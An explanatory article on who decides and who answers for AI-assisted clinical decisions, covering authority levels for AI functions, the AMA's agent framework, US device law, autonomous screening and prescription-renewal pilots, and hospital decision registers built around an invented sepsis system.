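# Clinical accountability for AI-assisted decisions: what the AI may do, who decides, and who answers

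## Who answers for a clinical decision, and what changes when AI takes part

Clinical accountability is the duty to explain and justify a medical decision and to face consequences for it. When artificial intelligence (AI) takes part in the decision, it is often unclear who holds that duty. Hospitals and practices now run software that estimates a patient's risk, marks suspicious areas on a scan, suggests a diagnosis or drafts an order for a physician to sign, and a few systems act without a person's approval. Much of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The company or team that builds a system is its developer, and the hospital, practice or health system that puts it into use is its deployer. Medicine had ways of dividing responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and equipment makers long before AI, and they remain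 the starting point for deciding who answers when AI takes part.

### Responsibility in ordinary care

A patient with pneumonia needs an intravenous antibiotic. A physician examines her, chooses the drug and dose, and signs the order. A pharmacist checks it, and a nurse gives the drug through an infusion pump. If the chart lists an allergy to that drug, the physician answers for the order, because signing it made it the physician's decision. The hospital answers for what no single clinician controls: whether it hired qualified nurses, trained them to use the pump, maintained the pump, and had a procedure for checking allergies. If the pump runs too fast because of a flaw in its design or manufacture, the manufacturer answers for the defect. One injury can involve all of them, and disputes over each party's share of the responsibility are common. But each share depends on what a person or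 organization did, which an investigator can usually find out.

*Artificial intelligence in primary care* sets out a settled sequence in which the physician evaluates the patient, decides, affirms the decision in good faith and takes professional responsibility for the outcome. The sequence works because the same person carries out every step and can explain each one.

### Authority, accountability and liability

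In everyday speech "responsible" covers at least four different things.

| | What it is | Who holds it in the antibiotic case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | Permission to make, approve or stop a given decision | The physician, for the prescription |
| Professional accountability | A clinician's duty to explain and justify their own conduct to patients, colleagues and the licensing body | The physician, and also the pharmacist and the nurse for their own steps |
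| Institutional accountability | An organization's duty to explain and justify how it staffs, equips and supervises care | The hospital's leadership |
| Legal liability | The legal duty to compensate for harm, as courts and statutes decide it | The physician, the hospital, the manufacturer or several of them, depending on the facts and the local law |

Accountability and liability often occur separately. If the pharmacist notices the allergy before the drug leaves the pharmacy, the patient is unharmed and nobody owes compensation, but the physician still has to explain the prescription. In many countries a hospital pays for a nurse's careless mistake even when its training and staffing were sound. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) makes a similar distinction between moral accountability and legal liability, either of which can exist without the other.

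*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that people frequently conflate legal liability, the clinician's responsibility, the hospital's governance duties and the vendor's obligations. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) has a similar list, with regulatory oversight in place of the vendor's obligations. Neither list has a separate entry for authority to decide, which most needs one when AI is involved. A hospital can give software authority by setting up a program to place an order, but accountability and liability have to stay with people and organizations. Software has no license to lose and no duty to explain itself to a patient's family, and a court cannot order an AI system to pay because it is not a legal entity.

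The American Medical Association (AMA), the US physicians' association, issued a non-binding framework in October 2026 for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Whether responsibility should work that way is contested, and there are several rival theories.

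### What AI changes

Suppose a clinic uses a triage tool, software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The tool classes one patient's chest pain as non-urgent, and the patient later has a heart attack. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* describes this case and asks who is responsible: the clinician who deferred to the tool, the company that developed it or the institution that bought it.

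The developer trained a model that turns symptoms and vital signs into a score. The clinic chose the score above which a patient counts as urgent, and decided who would see the result and when during the visit. A clinician then read "non-urgent" and sent the patient to the waiting room, where the patient waited too long. Even so, the following defenses can all be true. The developer may be able to show that the model was as accurate as its documentation promised. The clinic may be able to show that it picked a threshold within the recommended range and trained its staff. The clinician may be able to show that the tool rated the patient as low-risk and that the clinic's procedure was to go by the rating.

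The threshold has no real counterpart in the antibiotic case. Lowering it catches more true emergencies but also raises more false alarms. No developer can set one value that works best at every site, because patients and record-keeping differ. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online book for leaders of academic medical centers, describes a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. If the developer trained the model mostly on insured, English-speaking patients, it may need substantially different thresholds in an emergency department that serves many homeless or recently incarcerated people. Choosing the threshold is therefore a clinical decision about thousands of future patients. A committee often makes that decision months before any of them arrives, and the clinician on duty may not know what threshold it chose.

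*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* attributes the difficulty to this kind of interaction, where model design, local set-up, workflow and clinical use together cause harm. An infusion pump can also do harm through a mix of causes, but an engineer can generally test it on a bench and say whether it was defective. A risk model that misses one patient in ten may be working exactly as its developer described, so a missed patient does not by itself show that the model was defective.

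AI also weakens the usual grounds for holding the clinician to account. Many philosophers hold people morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Habli and colleagues applied both conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends treatment for sepsis. It analyzes 48 features of the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each four-hour window. The physician makes the final choice and meets both conditions for it, but the software has already interpreted the data in a way that the physician cannot change and often cannot see. For example, electronic records do not capture the water that a patient loses through skin and breath, so the system could recommend more fluid for someone who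 is visibly waterlogged.

Habli and colleagues argue that this leaves the physician with two bad options. Working out the treatment independently makes the system nearly pointless, and accepting its advice blindly means giving up control and understanding. They conclude that nobody involved, including developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability. For many uses, though, these don't seem to be the only options. A physician can check what the software has no data on, such as whether the patient is swollen, and leave the rest to the model. AI Clinician had also been tested only on past records when Habli and colleagues wrote, so their argument rests on how such a system works, not on any actual injury. But their basic observation that approving a recommendation is different from forming a judgment also holds for much simpler tools.

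The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says clinicians are shifting from making decisions directly to supervising automated ones. It compares this with the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, after which pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost some of their manual skill. Aviation responded with redesign, research and training, but AHRQ notes that clinicians may get a new tool with minimal explanation or training. A clinician in that position has the authority to decide but lacks much of the knowledge that would make it fair to hold them accountable for the result.

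Hospitals often do not settle in advance who answers for what, even where the AI appears to work well. In one study that Conteh and colleagues reviewed, software moved scans with a likely pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) up the radiologists' worklist, and the share of missed cases fell from 44.8% to 2.6%. The radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, yet it remained unclear who answered for 12 cases that were missed. A randomized trial of a sepsis predictor reported that the hospital death rate fell from 21.3% to 9.0%, but it also had no clear division of responsibility in case the system harmed a patient.

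Hospitals commonly divide the work of checking the models, too. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, reported that at three-quarters of hospitals, several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing the work is sensible because a data scientist and a ward physician will notice different faults, but it does not settle which of them must act when the model gets worse, or who answers if a patient is harmed as a result.

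Some writers call this an "accountability vacuum", but they use the phrase differently. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* uses it and says that the chest-pain case has no clear legal answer. Agyei uses it more narrowly, for a gap in how institutions assign and carry out responsibilities, and says expressly that some applicable law exists. The narrower use is better because courts and statutes already assign liability after an injury, with or without AI, but there is usually no assignment that everyone knew about beforehand.

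### The kinds of system in use

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, based on survey answers from 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals. The figure includes hospitals whose only AI tools are for billing or scheduling, so it is a poor guide to how many clinical decisions involve AI, which depends on the kind of system.

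Risk alerts come from models that read a patient's record as vital signs and test results are added, and estimate the chance of events such as sepsis, a fall or a return to hospital. When the estimate passes a threshold, a warning appears on someone's screen. Seventy percent of hospitals in the same survey used AI to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks. Results vary widely with local preparation. Cleveland Clinic reports that a new alert system found 46% more sepsis cases than its older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts. Poorly validated sepsis models elsewhere have produced so many alarms that clinicians grew slower to respond to real ones. The AI can also miss a case silently, raising no alert and leaving the clinician with nothing to review.

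Image-reading AI tools mark or classify findings on X-rays, CT scans, microscope slides or live video, and 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. The clinician normally looks at the same picture and so can, at least in principle, check the result independently. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says that responsibility raises different questions when a program with poor training data keeps misclassifying adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous, than when a physician disregards a correct reading. If software indicates that an examination of the upper gut was complete and disease is later found to have been present, the paper expects the physician to remain responsible, because the software only assists.

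Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary prose. A physician might ask one to summarize the research on a drug or to list possible causes of a set of symptoms. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Daily use of AI in general may be higher still. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of physicians said they used AI every day, though the survey was by Doximity, a vendor with an interest in the result. These assistants have no threshold for a hospital to set, and a physician can consult one that the hospital never bought or tested, in which case the deployer's share of the work may not be done at all.

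Note-writing tools record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and then attests to (signs as accurate). They are the most common application in the survey by Richwine and colleagues, used by 73% of hospitals. Their work is mostly clerical, but the next clinician to see the patient will rely on the note to make decisions. *Clinical Domain* warns about omissions in particular. The draft may leave out an allergy that the patient mentioned in passing, or record new chest pain as an old complaint, and still read as complete and well organized.

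Agents carry out a sequence of steps, such as reading a record, choosing a test and placing the order, instead of only returning text. They can also adjust later steps to the results of earlier ones, according to Ardic (2026) in *Clinical AI agents*, who found that the evidence for them is mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual work, with little testing in routine care. Clinical use is still rare. In a survey of 226 healthcare executives by an investment firm and a consultancy, 4% reported semi-autonomous or fully autonomous agents in clinical work, against 67% for billing and collecting payment (TechTarget, *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts*). Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, distinguish systems that prepare an order and hold it until a clinician authorizes it for that patient from systems that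 carry it out without that authorization. Authority levels, which run from informing a clinician to acting alone, address how far a hospital should let a given function go.

### The example: a sepsis system in an invented hospital

One product can combine several of these kinds, as in the example used from here on. The hospital and its software are invented, but the condition, sepsis, is real and common. It can begin with signs such as fever and a fast pulse, which also fit milder illnesses, and can progress to septic shock, in which fluids alone no longer keep the patient's blood pressure up. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

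The invented hospital has bought a sepsis system from a developer and connected it to its electronic records. The system calculates a risk score for every adult inpatient and updates it as new measurements come in. It has three functions:

- When a patient's score passes the threshold that the hospital has set, the system sends an alert to the nurse looking after that patient.
- It prepares a treatment order set, a bundle of prefilled orders for blood cultures, an antibiotic and intravenous fluid. Nothing in the bundle takes effect until a physician signs it.
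- If a first blood test shows a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up when the body's tissues are short of oxygen, the system orders a repeat test a few hours later by itself. It does so under a standing protocol, a written rule that the hospital's physicians approved in advance and that lets a defined step go ahead for any patient who meets its conditions. No clinician approves the individual order.

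## Deciding what the AI may do: inform, recommend or act

The sepsis system is sold as one product, but a single level of authority would be wrong for at least one of its functions. If a hospital committee let the whole product act on its own, the system could start an antibiotic in a patient who is allergic to it. If the committee required a signature for everything, a physician would have to approve every repeat lactate test, even overnight, and many of the tests would be late. An unnecessary lactate test means an extra blood draw, but an unnecessary antibiotic can cause a severe allergic reaction, and too much intravenous fluid can fill the lungs of a patient with heart failure.

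The evidence also differs between functions. A developer may have good data on how well the risk score separates patients with sepsis from those without it, but those data don't show whether the prefilled dose of fluid suits someone with kidney failure. A hospital therefore needs to set a separate authority level for each function, including any that the developer adds in a software update.

### Four levels

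The easiest way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if no human responds.

| Authority level | What the software does | If no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows a measurement, an estimate or a finding | Care continues as before, and nobody has proposed a change |
| Recommend | Proposes a particular diagnosis, test or treatment | The proposal lapses, and no order exists |
| Prepare for approval | Drafts an order or message and holds it | The draft waits unsigned, and nothing reaches the patient |
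| Act | Carries out the step itself | The step happens anyway |

In the hypothetical hospital, the AI informs the nurse as long as its alert gives only the patient's risk. If the alert also told the nurse to start treatment, the AI would be making a recommendation. The AI prepares the order set for approval, but it acts when it orders the repeat lactate test, because nobody approves the individual order.

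The test is most useful where a product's description is misleading. Suppose an order goes through after ten minutes unless a physician cancels it. The software is acting, because the order goes through even if the physician is too busy to respond, yet a vendor could fairly call the product "physician-supervised". The software that moves scans with a suspected lung clot up the radiologists' worklist is a less obvious case. It only informs the radiologist about the clot, but it acts on the queue, which it reorders whether or not anyone looks. Every scan it moves up makes another patient wait longer.

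A function with a low authority level can still be unsafe. If nobody answers a sepsis alert, the patient goes untreated. Wrong information can also spread widely before anyone acts on it. *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's (AHA) account of a panel at its leadership summit, gives an example from Intermountain Health. A nurse had noted that housekeeping was turning over a room, and a summarization tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". That mistake is easy to spot, but readers might miss a more plausible one.

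### Other scales

Engineers developed a finer scale for cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals needed one. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

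At level 5, the AI prepares an action for approval, and everything from level 6 upward counts as acting. Most committees could not use ten levels consistently, but the distinctions among the highest levels are worth keeping. For example, an AI that orders a repeat lactate test and always notifies the nurse is safer than one that leaves the nurse to find out when the laboratory calls.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each to a different degree. The sepsis alert only informs the physician, but the software does all the analysis behind it, and Habli and colleagues worried that the physician could neither see nor change that analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how automation affects its users, including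 their workload, alertness and skills, and then how reliable it is and how much harm a wrong action could do. They were most cautious about automating the choice of action when mistakes could do serious harm.

A third scale comes from billing. Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the AMA's code set for medical services, sorts AI by the work that the software does for the physician. Assistive software detects relevant data without analyzing them, and augmentative software analyzes or measures them. In both cases a physician still has to interpret the output and report on it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time. CPT divides autonomous services further into three levels:

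- At level I the software offers options that a physician has to put into effect.
- At level II it starts a step but alerts the physician, who can override it.
- At level III it starts managing the patient, and a physician who disagrees has to take the initiative.

These categories describe who interpreted the data, which makes sense for deciding what to pay for. They don't reliably show how much authority the software has, because software can be "autonomous" at level I and still change nothing until a physician acts. A hospital that sees "autonomous" in a vendor's brochure should ask which scale the vendor is using.

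The same problem arises with labels that look almost identical to the four levels here. *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy organization, lists four roles for AI: inform, suggest, collaborate and act. But "collaborate" covers AI that carries out a treatment plan while a clinician can intervene. On the scale used here, that counts as acting, because the treatment goes ahead if the clinician does nothing.

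### The AMA framework for AI agents

A scale describes the choices but doesn't help a hospital choose among them. The AMA's framework of October 13, 2026 addresses that problem for agents. Healthcare Dive's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that agents need particular care because they can complete several steps without human oversight, so a wrong decision can do significant harm before a clinician can intervene. The framework guides a hospital through four topics, which Kallur summarizes.

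The hospital first identifies the AI's task, its intended use, the patients it is for and the clinical setting. "Sepsis management" is too broad a description of the task, but "orders one repeat lactate test for adults on general wards whose first result was high" is specific enough to test. The setting matters because a rule that works on a surgical ward may be wrong for the maternity ward, where labor can raise a healthy woman's lactate and heart rate.

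The hospital next examines the evidence on the AI's performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and fit with the hospital's own patients. It does this more rigorously where failure would do more harm. In the invented hospital, the order set needs stronger evidence than the repeat test, even though a physician signs the order set, because a missed error in it would be more dangerous.

Evidence that an AI tool works elsewhere may not show that it will work in a given hospital. One expert in *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls local validation "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic Sepsis Model. The vendor had reported favorable performance for this widely used product, but when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed about two-thirds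 of the patients with sepsis.

The hospital then decides what the AI may do, under which conditions, and with what human or institutional oversight. Because oversight can be institutional, a clinician does not have to approve each step. For the repeat lactate test, the hospital might allow one automatic order per patient, let any nurse or physician cancel it, and have a laboratory physician review all such orders monthly. The hospital should also specify what happens when the system cannot read the first result.

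Under the framework, accountability depends partly on the authority the hospital has given each participant. A hospital needs to record these choices in a decision register that lists each function with its level, limits and owners.

The AMA wants hospitals to return often to the framework's questions about evidence and authority, on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Hospitals can then loosen or tighten oversight as the evidence, risk or technology changes.

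The hypothetical hospital could first have the system prepare each repeat lactate order for a physician to sign. After three months, it should have someone independently review a sample of charts to check how often the orders were appropriate. A high rate of signatures may only show that physicians sign without looking, and human checking can't catch every error. If the review finds that the orders were appropriate, the system may begin to place them itself. If the laboratory later changes its equipment or reference range, a physician must sign each order until someone has rechecked the system's orders.

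Hospitals must withdraw an AI's authority as routinely as they grant it. The repeat order follows a fixed rule, so the hospital will usually know when something relevant has changed. An agent that adapts through use is harder to supervise. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a concern that an agent approved in January could operate substantially differently by July. An annual review would be too late for such a system. If a hospital cannot tell when an agent's behavior has changed, it has a good reason not to let the agent act.

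### Where US device law draws the line

The AMA's framework is voluntary, while federal device law binds developers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

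- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a device that records signals, such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

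The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, from January 2026, replaced a September 2022 version. Under the earlier version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options did not meet the criteria. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That leaves more checking to hospitals, since developers can sell more products without FDA review.

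To review a recommendation independently, a clinician needs enough time as well as the power to reject it, and needs to know what information the software used, how it reached the recommendation, and how well its developer tested it. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to examine the reasoning. So the alert in the invented hospital would probably count as a device even though it has the lowest authority level. The repeat lactate order does not fit the exemption either, because it isn't a recommendation to anyone.

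Software regulated as a medical device can have less authority than software that is exempt. A program that only marks a spot on an X-ray is a device because it analyzes an image. A language model that recommends a particular drug to a physician, and shows the guideline behind its advice, may be exempt. A hospital therefore can't infer a function's authority level from its regulatory status. FDA authorization is good evidence that a regulator has examined a product for a stated use, but the hospital still has to decide what the product may do on its wards.

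### Two systems that act

The best-established case of autonomous clinical AI is an eye test for people with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, and many patients miss the regular eye exams that would detect the damage in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with the eye disease. A staff member in a primary care office photographs the patient's retinas, and the software interprets the photographs without a physician. It reports either that it has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

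In the trial behind the authorization, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. After a positive result, a specialist examines the patient and can correct a mistake. After a negative result, the patient goes home for a year without that check. The system therefore has the most authority when its result is negative, and about one in eight patients with more than mild disease received a negative result.

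Even so, letting the software act can be the better choice, because the alternative is often no examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to autonomous screening at their clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, against 22% in the second. Examinations are a necessary step in preventing sight loss, but the trial measured completed examinations and did not show that the patients kept more of their sight.

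Adoption has been slow. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, but Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 claims for autonomous retinal screening over roughly five years in a large database of US insurance claims. IDx-DR accounts for fewer than that, because competing FDA-authorized products use the same billing code.

Utah has gone further by letting AI renew some prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic. The patient answers questions, and Doctronic's software checks the prescription history and decides whether to renew. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug.

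Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew that class independently. This is earned authority in practice, but 250 cases can only rule out fairly high error rates. If the physicians found no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be roughly three divided by 250, which is 1.2%, or one renewal in 83. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm a mistake could do. A few extra weeks of an allergy pill will rarely matter, but renewing a blood thinner for someone who has begun to bleed could be fatal.

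Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so an injured patient has an insured company to claim against. This is an advantage over arrangements in which nobody has agreed to answer for the software. The figure most often quoted in the system's favor is the company's own finding that the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That finding concerns a different task and doesn't come from the pilot. It also doesn't show that the plans were safe, since the AI and the clinicians could miss the same problem. To judge the pilot, Utah would need to know how often the AI renewed a drug it should have stopped, and how many patients avoided a gap in treatment because of the AI.

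### Should AI act at all?

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", with physician oversight whenever patient care involves AI. The delegates also opposed letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to pay for care. Physicians Practice (2026) reported that they wanted decision support to give physicians information they can understand and evaluate. Two months later John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

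Some members wanted to go further. In March, the physician Roxanne Tyroch proposed a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), to the AMA's private practice section. The resolution cites the Utah pilot and a bill in Congress on AI prescribing. It calls for model laws that would stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards, the umbrella body for the boards that license physicians, from enabling independent licenses for AI.

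The AMA's existing policies, which the resolution reprints, leave more room. They call for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions", and they want a physician's judgment to come in earlier as the potential for harm rises. They also require developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for its failures, which would be an odd thing to require if the AMA thought such systems should not exist. (The AMA's separate liability framework belongs with the question of who should answer for harm.)

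The June principle and the October framework are hard to reconcile completely. If an AI function can earn more authority through evidence, a successful one should eventually be allowed to act, but a ban on autonomous AI decisions would prevent that however strong the evidence. The two fit together if a physician-approved protocol counts as physician oversight, because the AI is then carrying out a decision that physicians have already made. That reading works for the repeat lactate test, which follows a simple rule. It is less convincing for an agent that chooses among treatments, because nobody could have approved the particular choice in advance.

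Hospitals set different limits on what AI may do. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, requires a clinician between any AI tool and any patient for diagnosis or action. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, told the AHA panel that AI gets no special rule. But hospitals already let nurses order certain tests under standing protocols, without a physician approving each one. Read literally, CommonSpirit's requirement would be a special rule, because it would hold software to a stricter standard than a written protocol for the same blood test. There may be good reasons for the stricter standard, such as the speed at which software can repeat a mistake.

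WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals, lets an AI agent called ANNA speak to patients without a clinician on the line. ANNA handles more than 140,000 calls a month, and WellSpan limits it to safety monitoring and contacting patients about missed care. People review its interactions before WellSpan allows it more autonomy. The panel advised adjusting autonomy by degrees, according to the evidence, which is close to the AMA's October principle. A review after the call can improve the next version, but it may come too late for a patient who told the agent about chest pain.

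Supporters of autonomous AI think that keeping a human in the loop will eventually make care worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports on a 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argues that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians alone and physicians working with AI on cognitive tasks. The writers expect the gap to widen as the models improve and physicians who rely on them lose skills. They include University of Pennsylvania researchers, but also the head of an AI health company and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, both of whom stand to gain if the argument is right. The argument is also a forecast, with AI ready for "maybe many" real workflows by 2030, so it gives a hospital little reason to remove a safeguard today.

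The Cicero Institute relies more on the shortage of clinicians. It argues that long waits and closed rural hospitals are harming patients now, and that patients will turn to unregulated consumer apps if the health system offers them nothing. Its revised model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would let a state license a company to provide clinical services through AI, much as states license clinicians. Whether the company needs a license depends on the AI's role and the patient's condition:

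| Condition | Informs | Advises | Acts under supervision | Acts independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it orders tests, drugs or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | License | License |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | License | License | License |

The grid sensibly considers authority and clinical risk together, but the sepsis system shows how hard it would be to apply. The bill classifies a condition by how the patient appears at the time, and early sepsis can look like a mild infection, so the same function could fall into different rows for the same patient within hours. The repeat lactate order could fall into either of the last two columns. It fits the bill's definition of supervised AI because a clinician can cancel it, but it also fits the definition of fully autonomous AI because nobody has to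 supervise each case. The alert and the order set would probably need no license, because the bill excludes advice to a clinician who keeps the authority to decide.

Companies could start with a two-year provisional license under state supervision. During that time, the bill would limit patients' compensation for non-economic harm, such as pain, if the company had substantially complied with the rules. This would encourage companies to enter the market, but would leave some injured patients without full compensation. The bill also describes clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". But a state cannot take software out of the federal definition of a device, so a company might need both a state license and FDA authorization.

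Licensing would leave other problems unsolved. Rittenberg (2025), commenting on an earlier proposal for licensing medical AI, sees it as more flexible than current regulation but expects that some central review would still be needed before use. Who would oversee the AI's decisions and who would be liable for its errors also remained unsettled. A state license also would not show whether a system suits a particular hospital's patients. Bressman, another of the experts in the Penn LDI discussion, asks what it would mean for a hospital to credential a licensed model, as hospitals do with physicians before letting them perform particular procedures.

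The cases differ too much for a general ban or a general license to fit them well. The argument for letting AI act is strongest where the task is narrow, errors are usually recoverable and the realistic alternative is no care. Retinal screening meets those conditions reasonably well, and renewing low-risk drugs may too. An automatic antibiotic order in the invented hospital would not, because a physician is already in the building, the patient could be allergic, and the system can save at most the few minutes it takes someone to come and look.

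## Writing down who decides what

Even after a hospital committee has chosen a sensible authority level for every function, a night nurse may still not know what to do when an alert appears. She needs to know whether she is responsible for answering it, how quickly, and whom to call if she can't. The decision register lists this in one document, along with the other decision rights, meaning who may make, approve, override or stop each decision.

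Hospitals began with the simpler task of listing their tools. In September 2022 California's attorney general started writing to hospital chief executives to ask which commercial decision-making tools they used, what each was for, and who was responsible for checking whether it disadvantaged some groups of patients. Parker, Economou and Silcox write in *AI Governance in Health Systems* that the letters made clear that hospitals needed a central inventory. Such an inventory lists a hospital's tools but usually doesn't record who answers an alert at 2 a.m.

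### What goes into an entry

Each function has its own entry, which begins with a description narrow enough for a nurse to notice when the software does something else. It then lists the patients, the setting and the authority level.

Exclusions are the patients or actions that are off limits within that scope. An exclusion such as "no prefilled fluid for patients with heart failure" works only if the software can identify those patients. If a physician mentioned the heart failure in a typed note but never added it to the coded list of diagnoses, the software may prefill the fluid anyway. Whoever writes the exclusion should therefore record which data the software uses to apply it.

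The decision owner is the person or role that answers for the decision. For decisions made on the wards, a role such as "the physician who signs" works better than a personal name, because people change shifts and leave jobs. The duty roster then shows who holds the role at any hour.

Overriding and stopping need separate fields. A clinician who overrides the software rejects or changes its output for one patient. Someone who stops it switches the function off for a whole ward or hospital, including for patients it would have helped. Even so, someone with the authority to stop it should be available at all hours and shouldn't need a committee's consent. If a faulty update makes the system prefill ten times the right dose, each hour of delay exposes more patients to the error.

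The entry also has to cover what happens when nobody responds to an alert and what staff do when the software is down. An unanswered alert stays on the screen, but a crash can go unnoticed because nurses see no alerts, just as on a quiet night. The hospital therefore needs a way to warn the wards of a failure and a method of working without the system.

The last fields are the model version and the review date. Evidence applies to a particular version, so a hospital that doesn't know which version it is running can't tell whether the evidence still applies. The review date is there so that somebody checks even when nothing seems to have changed. The data going into the software can drift away from the data it was built on. *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* (Divakaran, 2026) cites a study that found clinically significant drift within 18 months of deployment, so a review every three years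 would have come too late.

### The four owners of a tool

In the invented hospital, the physician who signs an antibiotic order owns that decision for that patient. The same physician can't own the alert threshold, which affects every ward and which nobody on duty can change. The threshold belongs to a clinical lead, here the physician who serves as sepsis lead. The sepsis lead also owns the workflow: who receives an alert, how soon they must see the patient, and what they do next. Setting the threshold is a clinical decision because a higher threshold misses more patients. It can look like a technical matter because someone types it into a settings screen, and IT staff may want to raise it when nurses complain about false alarms.

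The clinical informatics manager is the technical owner and answers for updates, data connections and monitoring. The developer may do much of this work, but the hospital needs an employee who reads the developer's reports and acts when they suggest a problem. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues consulted require a person, chosen in advance, to monitor the use of each tool. Others schedule audits of their tools.

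An executive, here the chief medical officer, is responsible for deciding whether to deploy or retire the system. Parker and colleagues found that some health systems leave this decision to whoever pays for the tool, some to a central review group and some to senior executives. A budget holder knows what the tool costs and who wants it, but may be reluctant to retire something they argued for. An executive can also provide staff. If the alert needs a second nurse at night, the sepsis lead can ask for one but usually can't hire one.

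One person can hold several of these roles. Parker and colleagues describe governance teams of one to three members, and in a small hospital the sepsis lead may also be the chief medical officer. Listing the roles separately still helps, because it shows what somebody else must take over when that physician is on vacation.

### One accountable role for each decision

Most of these decisions involve several people, and a RACI matrix is a common way to set out who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person owns the outcome. Consulted people give their views before the decision, and informed people hear about it afterwards. "Responsible" is much narrower here than in everyday speech, and "accountable" corresponds to the decision owner in the register.

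| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat one patient for suspected sepsis | Physician who signs the orders | The same physician | The patient, the nurse, a pharmacist | The next shift |
| Change the alert threshold | Data analyst | Sepsis lead | Ward nurses, developer | Everyone who receives alerts |
| Install a software update | IT staff | Clinical informatics manager | Sepsis lead, developer | Ward managers |
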